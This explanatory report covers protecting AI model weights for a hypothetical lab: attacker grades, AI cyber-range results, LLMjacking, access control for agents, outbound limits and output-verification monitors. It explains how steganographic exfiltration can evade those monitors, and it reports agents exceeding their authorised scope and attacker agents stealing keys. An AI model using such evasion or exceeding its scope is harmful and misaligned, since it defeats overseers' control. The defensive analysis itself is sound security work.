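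Attackers also combine routes. The thieves who stole customer data from the American retailer Target first broke into its heating and air-conditioning contractor, then used the contractor's access to enter Target's network. At Northmoor, an attacker might use a hostile bug report to make a coding agent run a command that finds a password in an old file, then use the password to open a forgotten copy of a snapshot. Northmoor could prevent this theft by closing the AI-specific route, removing the exposed password or deleting the extra copy, and only the first of these measures concerns the model or its software.

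### How far to trust the framework

The experts largely agreed about the weaker attackers and the benchmarks for SL1 and SL2, but they disagreed deeply about OC4 and OC5. Some thought the SL3 benchmark was enough to stop every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about how many people could safely have access to the weights. Some insisted on a number in the low tens, while others considered cutting access that far unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

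More data might not settle these disputes soon, because states hide their most sophisticated attacks. Many of the national security experts said that most of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A middling score for OC5 may therefore be a compromise between two incompatible views rather than anyone's actual estimate.

All the scores are judgements. Most experts commented on only a minority of the routes, and the team merged their numbers, ranges and remarks into what it calls a conceptual "center of mass". The report is also inconsistent about how many routes are out of reach below OC4: eight in the main text, about a dozen in the summary, and nine when counted from the scores.

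A score of 1 covers chances of up to 20 per cent for a single operation, so an attack with that score is still possible. If ten groups each had a 10 per cent chance and their attempts were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 65 per cent. The rule for placing measures doesn't account for this, so a level may lack a defence against a route that one of many attackers of that grade will eventually manage to use.

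RAND also says that its benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. It defines a level by the attackers a system can stop, and each benchmark is RAND's estimate of the measures needed to stop them. A lab could adopt every measure in the SL3 benchmark without showing that it could stop a crime syndicate. A company that claims to be "at SL3" may have adopted the measures without testing whether they work.

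### What AI does to the attacker grades

The scores describe attackers as of 2024. Nevo and colleagues marked seven routes as likely to change very rapidly: the five AI-specific routes, social engineering and password cracking. They did not mark finding zero-days or turning a small foothold into wider access, and AI models have since improved greatly at both.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the second of these skills on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The network has about 20 machines in four sections, and AISI planted weaknesses in it. The attacker must complete 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete them all. It did so in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for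 the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. By July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

The Last Ones is an easy target because it has no planted obstacles, such as active defenders, and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore built harder networks. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research and has no planted attack route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol never took it over. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 out of 11 times and GPT-6.2 Astra 12 out of 12.

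The models started without a login and were told only to take control of the Windows systems in the research part of the network. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Both would fit within the several days and $1,000 that define an OC1 operation.

That comparison overstates what an amateur could do today. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, which a real attacker would have to get around. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected internal services from the start, without breaking in from outside. The network had automated protection on its machines but no security staff to notice an intruder, and one of Windows' built-in password defences was off. Help Net Security adds that AISI did not measure how much the models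 would help a human attacker.

Peter Haigh of the NCSC cautioned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or that it could evade a capable security team. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

Zero Energy mostly tests the route that RAND calls expanding illegitimate access. RAND scores this route 2 for OC1, 3 for OC2 and 5 for OC3. An amateur (OC1) who already had a foothold and an unrestricted copy of such a model might now do about as well on it as a crime syndicate (OC3) did in 2024.

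The evidence on zero-days is weaker but supports the same conclusion. Irregular, a security firm whose chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote the RAND report, tests models on real software and hardware without planted flaws. Some of its challenges require finding a new vulnerability, while others can be solved with a known one. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 39 per cent of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite", so the hardest work still seems to need human specialists.

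How soon weak attackers benefit depends partly on the progress of models whose weights anyone can download, because users can remove these models' safeguards. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best of them 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On The Last Ones, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released less than seven months earlier, at an estimated $46 per run instead of about $85.

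GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026. If the same gap held, an open model of similar ability would appear between January and April 2027. But AISI warns that its measurement does not predict whether open models will match the large jumps that closed models have made since April.

AI raises some scores more than others. A model can't give a hobbyist the money for a bribe, an agent to place on Northmoor's staff or a tap on its cables. Most of the routes that only states can use are physical or depend on people, and the tests provide little evidence about those. The budgets and headcounts that define the grades are still useful for describing an attacker. But the digital scores for OC1 and OC2 are probably now too low, which matters most to companies that planned on SL2 because they expected only lone hackers.

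Defenders can use the same models. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how AISI staff spent two weeks testing whether such models could find misconfigurations in the institute's own cloud systems. Finding a flaw helps only if someone fixes it before an attacker finds it. RAND's benchmarks include moderately frequent software updates at SL1 and very frequent ones only at SL3. In December 2026 Haigh advised organisations in general to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, not days.

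## Access control for people, services and AI agents

Access control means deciding, enforcing and recording which person, program or agent may do what to which resource. Companies use it to deal with attackers who log in with stolen passwords and employees who misuse their own, because fixing software flaws within hours doesn't stop either.

Suppose a Northmoor researcher wants to run an experiment on last night's snapshot of the model.

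1. The login system identifies her. She enters a password and touches a small device plugged into her laptop.
2. A policy service decides whether she may use the snapshot. It checks her role, her project and perhaps whether her laptop has the latest updates.
3. The storage server enforces the decision, opening the snapshot to her experiment only if the policy service has approved.
4. The server records who asked for what, when, and with what result.

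Each step can fail while the others work. A thief who has the researcher's password and device will pass as her. If the rules give every researcher access to every snapshot, the decision step will never refuse a researcher. Enforcement fails when someone leaves a copy of a snapshot on a server that doesn't check requests with the policy service. Records are of little use if nobody reads them.

Northmoor's rules might look like this:

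| | Weights | Training code | Logs | Cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Run experiments, no copying | Read; propose changes | Read those of own experiments | Submit jobs |
| Infrastructure engineer | None, except to move a copy with two approvals | Read; propose changes | Read system logs | Administer machines |
| Contractor | None | Read one project | None | None |
| Inference service | Load the current model | None | Add entries | Use the machines that serve customers |
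| Coding agent | None | Read one project; propose changes | Read those of own tests | Run tests on one isolated machine until the task ends |

Nobody in the table may edit or delete logs, because an intruder who could do so would erase the evidence.

More people can reach the weights than the weights column shows. An infrastructure engineer who administers the cluster could read the weights from the memory of the machines that serve customers. Anyone who can change the inference service's code could make it send the weights elsewhere. RAND therefore treats code that can access the weights, and any settings that affect the system's security, as sensitive in the same way as the weights. Northmoor's count of people with access should include everyone who can change that code or those settings.

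### How the main mechanisms work

Least privilege means giving each account only the permissions its task needs. The contractor in the table can read one project, so someone who steals the contractor's password can read only that project. The principle is easy to apply on a person's first day but harder later, because people change teams and rarely ask to have their old access removed.

Hardware security keys protect against fake login pages, which can defeat ordinary two-step logins. If Northmoor texts its staff a six-digit code, a fake page can ask for both the password and the code and pass them to the real site within seconds. A hardware key holds a secret that never leaves the device. The site sends a random number, the browser adds the address of the page the user is on, and the key uses its secret to sign both. On a fake page the signature covers the wrong address, so the real site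 rejects it.

Temporary permissions expire unless someone renews them. If a researcher needs access to a model's weights for only four weeks of the year, and has permission only for those weeks, a thief who takes over her account at a random moment has about a one in 13 chance of finding the permission active. The thief could wait until it is active, but would risk discovery in the meantime.

In a zero-trust network, each server checks the user, the device and the permission for every request, including requests from inside the office. Older networks check people at the network's edge and then largely trust whatever is connected, so an intruder who takes over a printer can request documents from file servers.

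If two people must approve a sensitive action, no single account can carry it out. This works only if the company also blocks ways to bypass the approval, such as an emergency option that skips it or a folder where an engineer can open the files directly.

RAND's benchmarks introduce these mechanisms gradually, with each level adding to the ones below.

| | SL1 | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
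| Least privilege | A few broad roles, such as engineering or IT | Frequent removal of unneeded permissions | Limits on how many people have each kind of weight access | |
| Login | Password plus a text message or app | Hardware key for sensitive actions | | Random passwords and keys of at least 128 bits |
| Temporary permissions | | | No permanent access to the weights; periodic renewal | |
| Zero trust (stages set by the US agency CISA) | Traditional | Initial | Advanced | Optimal |
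| Approval by two people | | | Changes to sensitive code | A wait of at least 24 hours before changes to code that controls weight access |
| Records | Who opened the weights, and when | All sensitive actions, in a log nobody can edit | Sample checks by staff; automated alarms for unusual activity | Hardware that prevents editing; an alarm for any unfamiliar behaviour |

The 24-hour wait at SL4 guards against an attacker who controls several employees' laptops. Without it, the attacker could propose a malicious change from one laptop and approve it from another overnight, before anyone else saw it.

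SL3 limits how many people may have each kind of access to the weights. Up to 100 may run their own code on the weights through a system that restricts how much data comes out, up to 50 may work on the weights directly in an isolated network, and up to 20 may copy them. These numbers are only rough guides, since the experts disagree about them. They also do little to restrict a small company. Northmoor could let a third of its staff run code on the weights through the restricted system and still be within the limit.

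### The arithmetic of accounts

Northmoor has 300 staff but could easily have 3,000 accounts, including those for programs, test machines and agents. Suppose that every account can read the weights and that each has a 0.1 per cent chance of being compromised in a year, independently of the others.

Each account has a 0.999 chance of staying safe for the year, so the chance that all 3,000 stay safe is 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5 per cent. The chance that at least one is compromised is therefore about 95 per cent. If only 30 accounts can read the weights, the chance that at least one of them is compromised is about 3 per cent.

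If reading the weights requires two of those 30 accounts, the chance that an attacker compromises enough of them in a year is about 0.04 per cent, or roughly one year in 2,300. This is what remains after subtracting the chance that none is compromised (97.04 per cent) and the chance that exactly one is (2.91 per cent).

This last figure counts any two compromises in the same year, even months apart, so it is too high if Northmoor usually discovers a stolen account within days. It also assumes that compromises are independent, which makes it too low, probably by much more, because compromises tend to come in groups. One attacker sends the same fake login page to the whole company, the laptops all run the same software with the same flaws, and an intruder in one account looks for the passwords to others.

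All the accounts may also depend on a single login system. In 2022 the Lapsus$ group broke into Okta, which manages logins for other companies, and RAND reports that this gave the group access to 366 of them. In the Storm-0558 attack, intruders used one cryptographic key they had obtained to forge proof of login for Microsoft's Outlook, and got into accounts at dozens of organisations. The victims' own rules about who could read which mailbox didn't stop the intruders, because the forged logins looked genuine.

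A small shared risk can change the result. Suppose there is a 0.5 per cent chance each year of an event that exposes all 30 accounts at once. The chance of losing at least one account rises only from 3.0 to 3.4 per cent, but the chance of losing two or more rises more than twelvefold, from 0.04 to 0.54 per cent. Cutting the number of accounts from 30 to 20 would lower the latter only to 0.52 per cent. Once Northmoor has a two-person rule, it therefore gains more by protecting the login system, or by having the second approver use a separate one, than by removing a few more people from the list.

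### Service accounts and stolen keys

A service account is an account that a program uses. Northmoor's inference service needs one because a machine may restart when nobody is there to touch a hardware key, and it must then reload the weights by itself. The program usually proves its identity with a stored secret, and anyone who copies the secret can pose as the program. Northmoor's customers connect their software to its model in much the same way, using a string of characters called an API key.

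Criminals steal such keys and look for models that their owners have left open to the internet so they can run AI at someone else's expense, a practice called LLMjacking. In October 2026 the security firm Symantec published findings from a honeypot (a decoy system) that imitated an unprotected AI service. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the honeypot received more than 127,000 outside requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most were searches for reachable models, attempts to use stolen keys, or probes for exposed configuration files, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*.

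One request to the decoy contained the complete instructions for an attacking agent. The agent's operators apparently mistook the decoy for a working model and intended it to plan break-ins for up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The model's owner would have paid the bill, while the operators would have stayed hidden and avoided the account bans that an AI provider might impose.

The honeypot did not run the agent's tools, so Symantec learned what the operators intended but not what they had achieved elsewhere. Its report also doesn't give the number of attackers or successful break-ins, as TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* points out. Zenity Labs' *bring your own agent* describes similar activity by three operators, who used Zenity's decoys to power hacking and reverse-engineering tools between March and May 2026.

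Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published in November, draws on real break-ins investigated by Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm. Some victims ran up more than $100,000 in charges in a day, and in some attacks the total reached $1 million, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026). Google also found services that pool and resell stolen access, including one that charged about $60 a month for what would legitimately cost $100 to $250.

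The thieves most often got in with a stolen cloud credential, such as a service account key or a session token. A site gives the browser a session token after login so that the user need not log in again for every page. Someone who copies the token can skip both the password and the hardware key. One group set up a fake portal and tricked visitors into pasting in data that contained an active token. RAND's SL2 benchmark would limit this kind of theft because it requires users to touch their hardware key again before any sensitive action if more than a short time, such as 60 seconds, has passed since the last touch.

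Some intruders also created their own accounts so they could return later, and disguised one as an internal tool for reducing bills. A company that regularly checks which accounts exist and who asked for them might notice such additions.

Amazon described a campaign in which attackers' AI agents stole API keys from exposed AI applications, tested them and added them to a shared pool that paid for the models the agents ran on. The campaign ran from 3 October until Amazon disrupted it on 5 November. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* reports that the operators had their agents grade each credential by whether it worked and what it gave access to. The attackers may not have breached every target in the agents' records.

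That grading is a good argument for applying least privilege to programs. A stolen customer key lets a thief use Northmoor's model but not copy the weights file. The inference service's credential can load the weights, so Northmoor should limit it to the current model and the machines that serve customers, and have it expire and be replaced automatically after an hour or so.

A spending limit on customers' keys can prevent much of the loss from a theft. In one of Google's cases, a thief made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges. If the charges built up at a steady rate, a limit of $10,000 a day would have cut the thief off after about five minutes. The limit would not have revealed the theft any earlier, because careful thieves first test a key with requests too small to set off an alarm.

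### Agents as account holders

An AI agent that works on Northmoor's code also needs an account. It is safer to give the agent its own identity, name a person responsible for it, and limit its permissions to one task. Those permissions should expire when the task ends. Running the agent under the account of the engineer who started it is easier, but the agent then inherits all of that engineer's permissions, including those irrelevant to the task, and the logs do not distinguish the agent's actions from the engineer's.

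The agent may not need to hold any keys. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* points out that nobody can extract credentials from an agent's sandbox, the isolated environment it runs in, if they never enter it. This is true whether the threat is a malicious user or the model's own unexpected behaviour. At Northmoor, a small program outside the sandbox could hold the key to the code store. The agent would send each change to this program, which would check that the change is for the right project, add the key and forward the change. The agent could still submit harmful changes to that project, so it also needs narrow permissions and a human reviewer.

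The reviewer should probably not be another copy of the same model. Two copies have the same weaknesses, so a hostile instruction that misleads one may well mislead the other, and their approvals are not independent.

Northmoor also has to read its agents' logs. An agent can take thousands of actions in a night, far more than a person could check the next morning. The problem became public in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had acted outside their authorised scope. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, notes that by the company's own account its earliest incident, in April, went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The letter is hostile to Anthropic, but the dates suggest that the company had recorded the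 behaviour without reviewing the transcripts.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) set out the company's response. Anthropic planned new rules for outside testers and changes to containment, monitoring and the models themselves, and it assigned 150 product engineers to work mainly on security, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026) reports that the new measures included hardened sandboxes, real-time monitoring and stricter controls on training. OpenAI had announced its own plans for tighter security a week earlier and published an independent review by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic said it was planning a review with METR too.

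Sandboxes and real-time monitoring are the more reassuring changes because they can work even when a model misclassifies a forbidden action as allowed. A hardened sandbox still enforces the limit, and real-time monitoring could cut detection time from months to minutes. But an announcement is only weak evidence that the controls work. An outside reviewer could get better evidence by having an agent attempt a forbidden action in a safe setting and timing how long the company takes to stop it.

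### Shared machinery

Access control serves both kinds of security work. Limiting what an email assistant may do while it reads a stranger's message is secure engineering, and deciding which employees may read the model weights is company-wide information security. For both, Northmoor needs identities, rules, a program that enforces the rules, and a log, and it could use the same software.

A mismatch between tools and account permissions is most likely with the coding agent. Suppose the engineers who build the agent give it a single tool, which runs tests, and the IT department starts it under a senior researcher's account. Each decision looks reasonable to the team that made it. But a test is a program, so the agent can write one that opens any file the researcher can open, including files that contain other passwords. Someone at Northmoor has to review the agent's tools and account permissions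 together to catch this.

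## Protecting model weights from being copied

Losing the weights would hurt Northmoor more than losing any other file a badly configured agent might open, because most of the company's spending went into producing them. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. Reproducing such a model would take chips, data and know-how, but a thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers), which the file itself may reveal, and enough computing power to run it. In 2024 RAND put the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens.

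Northmoor could not supervise the use of a stolen copy or take it back, just as it could not with a published model. The copy would include the model's trained refusals, but Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security* that a thief can remove them.

According to RAND, at least one and arguably two of the most capable models of their time have leaked irreversibly, a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Both companies had already given copies to outsiders, so the leaks do not contradict the finding mentioned earlier that nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of weights.

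The weights are stored in a very large file, which helps the defender because moving it takes time and leaves traces. It also helps that few people need to read the whole file. Many people at Northmoor use the model, but most only need to send it an input and see what it does. RAND therefore considers weights easier to protect than an architecture, which more people need to know and which an engineer can memorize and take with them.

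### From storage to the customer

Northmoor's weights are in storage most of the time, as the current model, older snapshots and backups. The main danger there is a forgotten copy. Thiergart, who co-leads an industry group working towards RAND's SL5, said in May 2025 that researchers at some labs still kept weights on their own machines, including laptops, though she expected this to become less common. Northmoor should delete its stray copies and keep the rest in a few central stores, where it can apply one set of rules and keep one log.

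It should also encrypt each copy. Encryption scrambles the file using a key, typically a random 256-bit number, and a thief who steals the terabyte file without the key can't read it. A separate key service holds the keys and releases one only to an approved program. (The previous section covers who may approve access.) Encryption leaves Northmoor with a much smaller secret to protect, but also one that is easier to smuggle out, since a 256-bit key fits on a slip of paper. If every copy has its own key, a leaked key decrypts only one of them.

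To start serving a new model, Northmoor sends the file over a network to the rented cluster. An attacker could tap the connection or make the store send the file to the wrong machine. Northmoor encrypts the connection, authenticates the machines at both ends, and lets the store send weights only to machines on a list. Northmoor also needs the company that owns the cluster to protect its end. Anthropic requires outside partners that host its models to have controls equivalent to its own, including audit logs, protection against insiders and separation from other customers' systems.

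The cluster then loads the weights into the memory of its GPUs. The machine has to decrypt them before using them, because methods for calculating with encrypted numbers are far too slow for a large language model. Once they are decrypted, the encryption used in storage and transport no longer protects them from the machine's administrators. Northmoor can remove remote login and debugging tools from these machines, and can use confidential computing, explained below, to keep out the machine's operator.

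The inference program that serves customers should only accept and return text. Software for staff can be similarly limited, for example by returning only the score from a researcher's experiment. In October 2024 Anthropic said it planned to give its researchers tools that work without direct access to the weights. People who study a model's internal calculations need to see more than a score, so a lab that employs them will probably have to allow some wider access.

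Northmoor should monitor every stage, but legitimate transfers of the weights can make a theft hard to spot. One solution, included in Anthropic's 2024 plans, is to plant fake weights as bait. Nobody has a legitimate reason to open a decoy, so a single attempt justifies an investigation.

### What a slow connection buys

An attacker who gets past all of these controls still has to move the file out of the building. A model with a trillion weights at 8 bits each takes up one terabyte, as does Northmoor's model, which has half as many weights at 16 bits each. The transfer time depends on the speed of the connection to the outside.

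| Outbound speed | Time to move 1 TB |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |

At the highest speed, the thief would probably finish before anyone at Northmoor had read the alarm, while at the lowest the security team would have three months to notice. Limiting outbound speed is therefore an unusually good defence for weights. It is a poor defence for passwords or research notes, which are so small that a thief could copy them out almost instantly at any of these speeds.

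The limit has to apply to all exits combined. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an attacker who controls 10,000 servers and has each one leak a ten-thousandth of the weights. A thief can also shrink the file. Northmoor stores each weight at 16 bits, and a thief who accepted a somewhat worse model could round each one to 4 bits, which would cut the time needed to copy them out from 93 days to 23.

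If software enforces the limit, an attacker who takes over that software can lift it. Northmoor would do better to send all outbound traffic through a device that physically cannot exceed the limit. It could still use fast links between its own secure sites, for backups and new models, as long as those links don't lead to the open internet.

A delay helps only if someone notices the theft before it is complete. Anthropic took about three months to notice the agent incident described earlier, and a thief limited to one megabit per second could copy a terabyte in about that long.

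Northmoor also has to set the limit high enough to deliver the output its customers pay for. Suppose it serves a million tokens a second, each chosen from a vocabulary of about 131,000. Identifying each token takes 17 bits, so the service sends out 17 megabits per second. An attacker who controlled the inference server and used every one of those bits to carry weights could send out the full terabyte in about 5.4 days.

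### Checking the output against an honest copy

An attacker can hide model weights in ordinary prose, a technique called steganography. Where either "large" or "big" would fit, the server could choose "large" to send a 1 and "big" to send a 0. An accomplice who is also a customer then reconstructs the bits from the answers. This carries far less than 17 bits per token, but the answers look normal. Raw weights sent as text would be gibberish, so customers would complain, and simple filters could catch the output, for example by measuring how improbable each answer looks.

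Rinberg and colleagues proposed a way to catch such choices. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. Someone with the same model, prompt and seed can repeat the process and should get the same token. Their system works in three steps.

1. The server that handles customers' requests logs each prompt and answer, together with the seed and the versions of the model and code.
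2. An isolated verification server, which has a trusted copy of the model, replays a random sample of the answers.
3. The security team investigates when the answers differ from the replay by more than a set threshold.

Replaying an answer is faster than generating it because the verifier already has the complete text and can process all the tokens in parallel, which typically gives 3 to 10 times the throughput. Mathematical proofs that a server ran the model correctly would give a stronger guarantee, but for models the size of Meta's Llama 2, producing a proof takes hundreds to thousands of seconds per token.

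Even an honest server's output doesn't always match the replay, because computers round numbers as they calculate, and GPUs may add the same numbers in a different order depending on how many customers they are serving. When two tokens are almost tied, these tiny differences can decide which one is chosen. Rinberg and colleagues measured how much honest servers vary and flagged tokens that this variation was unlikely to explain. An attacker who wants to stay hidden can then deviate from the replay only where an honest server might also have done so.

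On Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, they report that this left the attacker less than 0.5 per cent of the original capacity, a slowdown of at least 200 times. In their example, stealing a one-terabyte model takes more than 200 days instead of about one. If the same factor applied to Northmoor, its 5.4 days would become about three years, by which time the model would probably be obsolete. But the largest models tested had about 30 billion parameters, and the result depends on demanding assumptions: the logs and the verification server are secure, the attacker can't predict which answers the verifier will check, and there is no other way to get data out of the inference server.

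The method would also fail if someone had trained the model itself to output parts of its weights, because the trusted copy would output them too and the verifier would find no mismatch.

False alarms are a further problem. Rinberg and colleagues give a rate below 1 per cent in their abstract but 0.01 per cent in their introduction. Their rule judges each token separately. If Northmoor checked one token in 100, it would get 100 false alarms a second at a rate of 1 per cent and one a second at 0.01 per cent, which is still more than any security team could investigate.

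*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested the rule as an alarm that goes off at the first token it classes as dangerous. In simulated streams of 250 answers from four models, the alarm never caught an attacker who did not know the seed, and it went off on every matching stream of honest answers. The rule classed a token as dangerous only if it was both unlikely given the seed and outside the model's eight most likely choices. The alarm missed the attacker because the attacker always used one of the most likely tokens, and it went off on honest streams because rounding errors occasionally produced an unlikely one. The test was somewhat harsh, because the 2025 paper had left operators to decide how to combine evidence from many tokens.

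The replacement judges whole answers and accumulates evidence over time. It looks for mismatches at points where one token was clearly ahead, since rounding rarely explains those. Suppose that at most 10 per cent of honest answers contain such a mismatch. The monitor starts with a score of 1 and might multiply it by 5.5 after each answer with such a mismatch and by 0.5 after each answer without one. On honest traffic the average multiplier is then at most 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the score does not grow on average. If an attack raises the share of mismatched answers to half, each pair of answers typically multiplies the score by 5.5 × 0.5 = 2.75, and the score passes 200 after about a dozen answers.

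The alarm goes off when the score reaches 200. Ville's inequality guarantees that a score of this kind has at most a 1 in 200 chance of getting that high on honest traffic, however long the monitor runs. Allowing another 1 in 200 for errors in estimating the honest rate brings the total chance of a false alarm to at most 1 per cent. The real monitor averages seven such scores, each with a different definition of a clear mismatch, and adjusts the multipliers as it runs.

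The monitor caught the attacker who did not know the seed in every stream, usually within 6 to 14 answers, and never raised an alarm on honest traffic. An attacker who knows the seed is harder to catch because they can see where the near-ties are and hide data only there. On Qwen3-32B, the monitor caught this attacker every time at 0.026 bits per token. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, where honest mismatches are more common and make the hidden data harder to detect, it never caught the attacker, even at 0.030 bits per token.

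At 0.03 bits per token, Northmoor's service would take more than eight years to leak a terabyte. But it could leak a 256-bit encryption key in about 8,500 tokens, which it generates in less than a hundredth of a second. An attacker who had already copied an encrypted backup could use the key to decrypt it. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues accept that output checking may slow bulk theft enough but cannot prevent the loss of small secrets.

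The test streams were short, so a longer run might have caught some of the slower attacks. But the guarantee against false alarms holds only while customers send the same mix of prompts as during calibration. Customers change their habits, so Northmoor would have to recalibrate the monitor, and an attacker could try to influence the traffic used for recalibration.

### Anthropic's limits on outbound data

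Anthropic has started to use both outbound limits and output checks. Warr, who co-wrote both papers on output checking, works there. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 under a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), as a precaution, before determining whether the model was dangerous enough to need them. Anthropic singled out one of more than 100 security controls as especially suited to protecting weights: a limit on the flow of data out of the computing environments that hold them.

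Anthropic called the limits preliminary. It expected to lower them until even an attacker who had compromised much of Anthropic's other security would find it very difficult to take the weights before being detected. The announcement gave no figure, so outsiders cannot tell whether the delay was closer to 13 minutes or 93 days. The work was also useful because Anthropic had to find out how data was leaving its systems before it could limit the flow.

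The ASL-3 standard covers threats from criminal gangs, corporate spies, ordinary insiders and untargeted state-sponsored attacks, among others. It excludes sophisticated insiders and other attackers working for states. Anthropic said that it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection, and that the limits on outbound data were a step towards this.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, commits the company to maintaining or improving the ASL-3 protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. Its summary of those protections mentions "a number of noteworthy security controls" without singling out the outbound limits, and allows specifics to change as long as the measures remain at least as robust. Anthropic may have tightened the limits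 since 2025, but the policy doesn't commit it to any particular speed limit. For more dangerous models, the policy recommends that the whole industry reach roughly RAND's SL4, but Anthropic does not promise to do so alone.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, reports that by 19 October 2026 the company had built a prototype that checks whether the answers from its production service come from a specific set of weights. The company had also begun digitally signing all token traffic inside its systems to detect alterations, and had found one very rare, harmless fault this way. The roadmap does not state how slow a leak the prototype could detect.

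Anthropic's view of isolated networks changed over the same year. In May it doubted they were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would slow its staff down, and it planned to run inference in isolated environments soon. It had put less work into physical security to match. An isolated inference server still has to send answers to customers, so Anthropic would need to limit and check that output.

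### Confidential computing and attestation

Northmoor rents its cluster, so the provider's administrators control the machines that decrypt its weights. Confidential computing is meant to let Northmoor use those machines without trusting the administrators. It combines hardware-isolated memory with attestation. The processor sets aside an area of memory that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. Attestation is a statement, signed by the hardware, that identifies the hardware and the code it is running.

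1. Northmoor sends its inference program to a rented server. The processor loads the program into the protected area and encrypts that part of memory with a key that stays inside the chip. The provider's own software sees only encrypted data.
2. The processor computes a hash, or fingerprint, of the program.
3. Northmoor's key service sends the server a random number. The hardware returns a statement containing that number, the hash and details of the chip, signed with a secret key that the chip's maker has certified. (How chip makers protect their signing keys is a matter for a later section.) The GPU produces a similar statement about itself.
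4. The key service checks the signatures and compares the hash with that of the approved program. The random number shows that the statement is new and not a recording of an old one.
5. If everything matches, the key service sends the key for the weights through an encrypted channel that ends inside the protected area. The program decrypts the weights there and passes them to the GPU over another encrypted link.

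An administrator at the provider who copied the server's memory would get encrypted data, and one who changed the program would change its hash and never receive the key. Attestation does not show that the approved program is free of flaws. If a customer used a bug to take over the running program, its hash at loading would still have been correct, so Northmoor would also need the outbound limits and output checks.

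### The physical attacks of 2025

In autumn 2025 three academic attacks showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat much of this protection cheaply. The most relevant to AI was TEE.fail, which researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published in October. (TEE stands for trusted execution environment, another name for the protected area.)

TEE.fail exploits a compromise that chip makers made for speed. Server processors encrypt the same data at the same memory location identically every time. Someone who can watch data travel between the processor and its memory can therefore spot repetitions and sometimes work out secrets from them. The researchers recorded this traffic with a device that sits between a memory module and the circuit board, which they built from parts costing less than $1,000. They also needed administrator-level control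 of the server's software, which a dishonest operator would already have.

With this setup they extracted secret keys from the protected areas of current Intel and AMD server processors that use DDR5, the latest generation of server memory. On Intel machines, these included the key that signs attestations. An attacker with that key can pass off an unprotected server as a protected one. The researchers showed that forged attestations could also undermine Nvidia's confidential computing for GPUs, because it relies on a protected processor beside the GPU. In Northmoor's case, the key service would find a valid signature and the approved hash, then send the attacker the key for the weights.

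Two related attacks on older DDR4 memory had appeared a few weeks earlier. WireTap, also from Georgia Tech and Purdue, extracted an Intel attestation key in a similar way. Battering RAM, from a team that included KU Leuven researchers, used a device costing about $50 to redirect memory traffic and defeated protections from Intel and AMD.

Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to withstand such physical attacks, and AMD said it planned no fix. Nvidia said physical security could reduce the risk. The replies match the limits the companies had stated before, but they offer little reassurance to a company that rents its machines. Northmoor wanted confidential computing largely to protect against the provider, whose technicians can most easily open a server.

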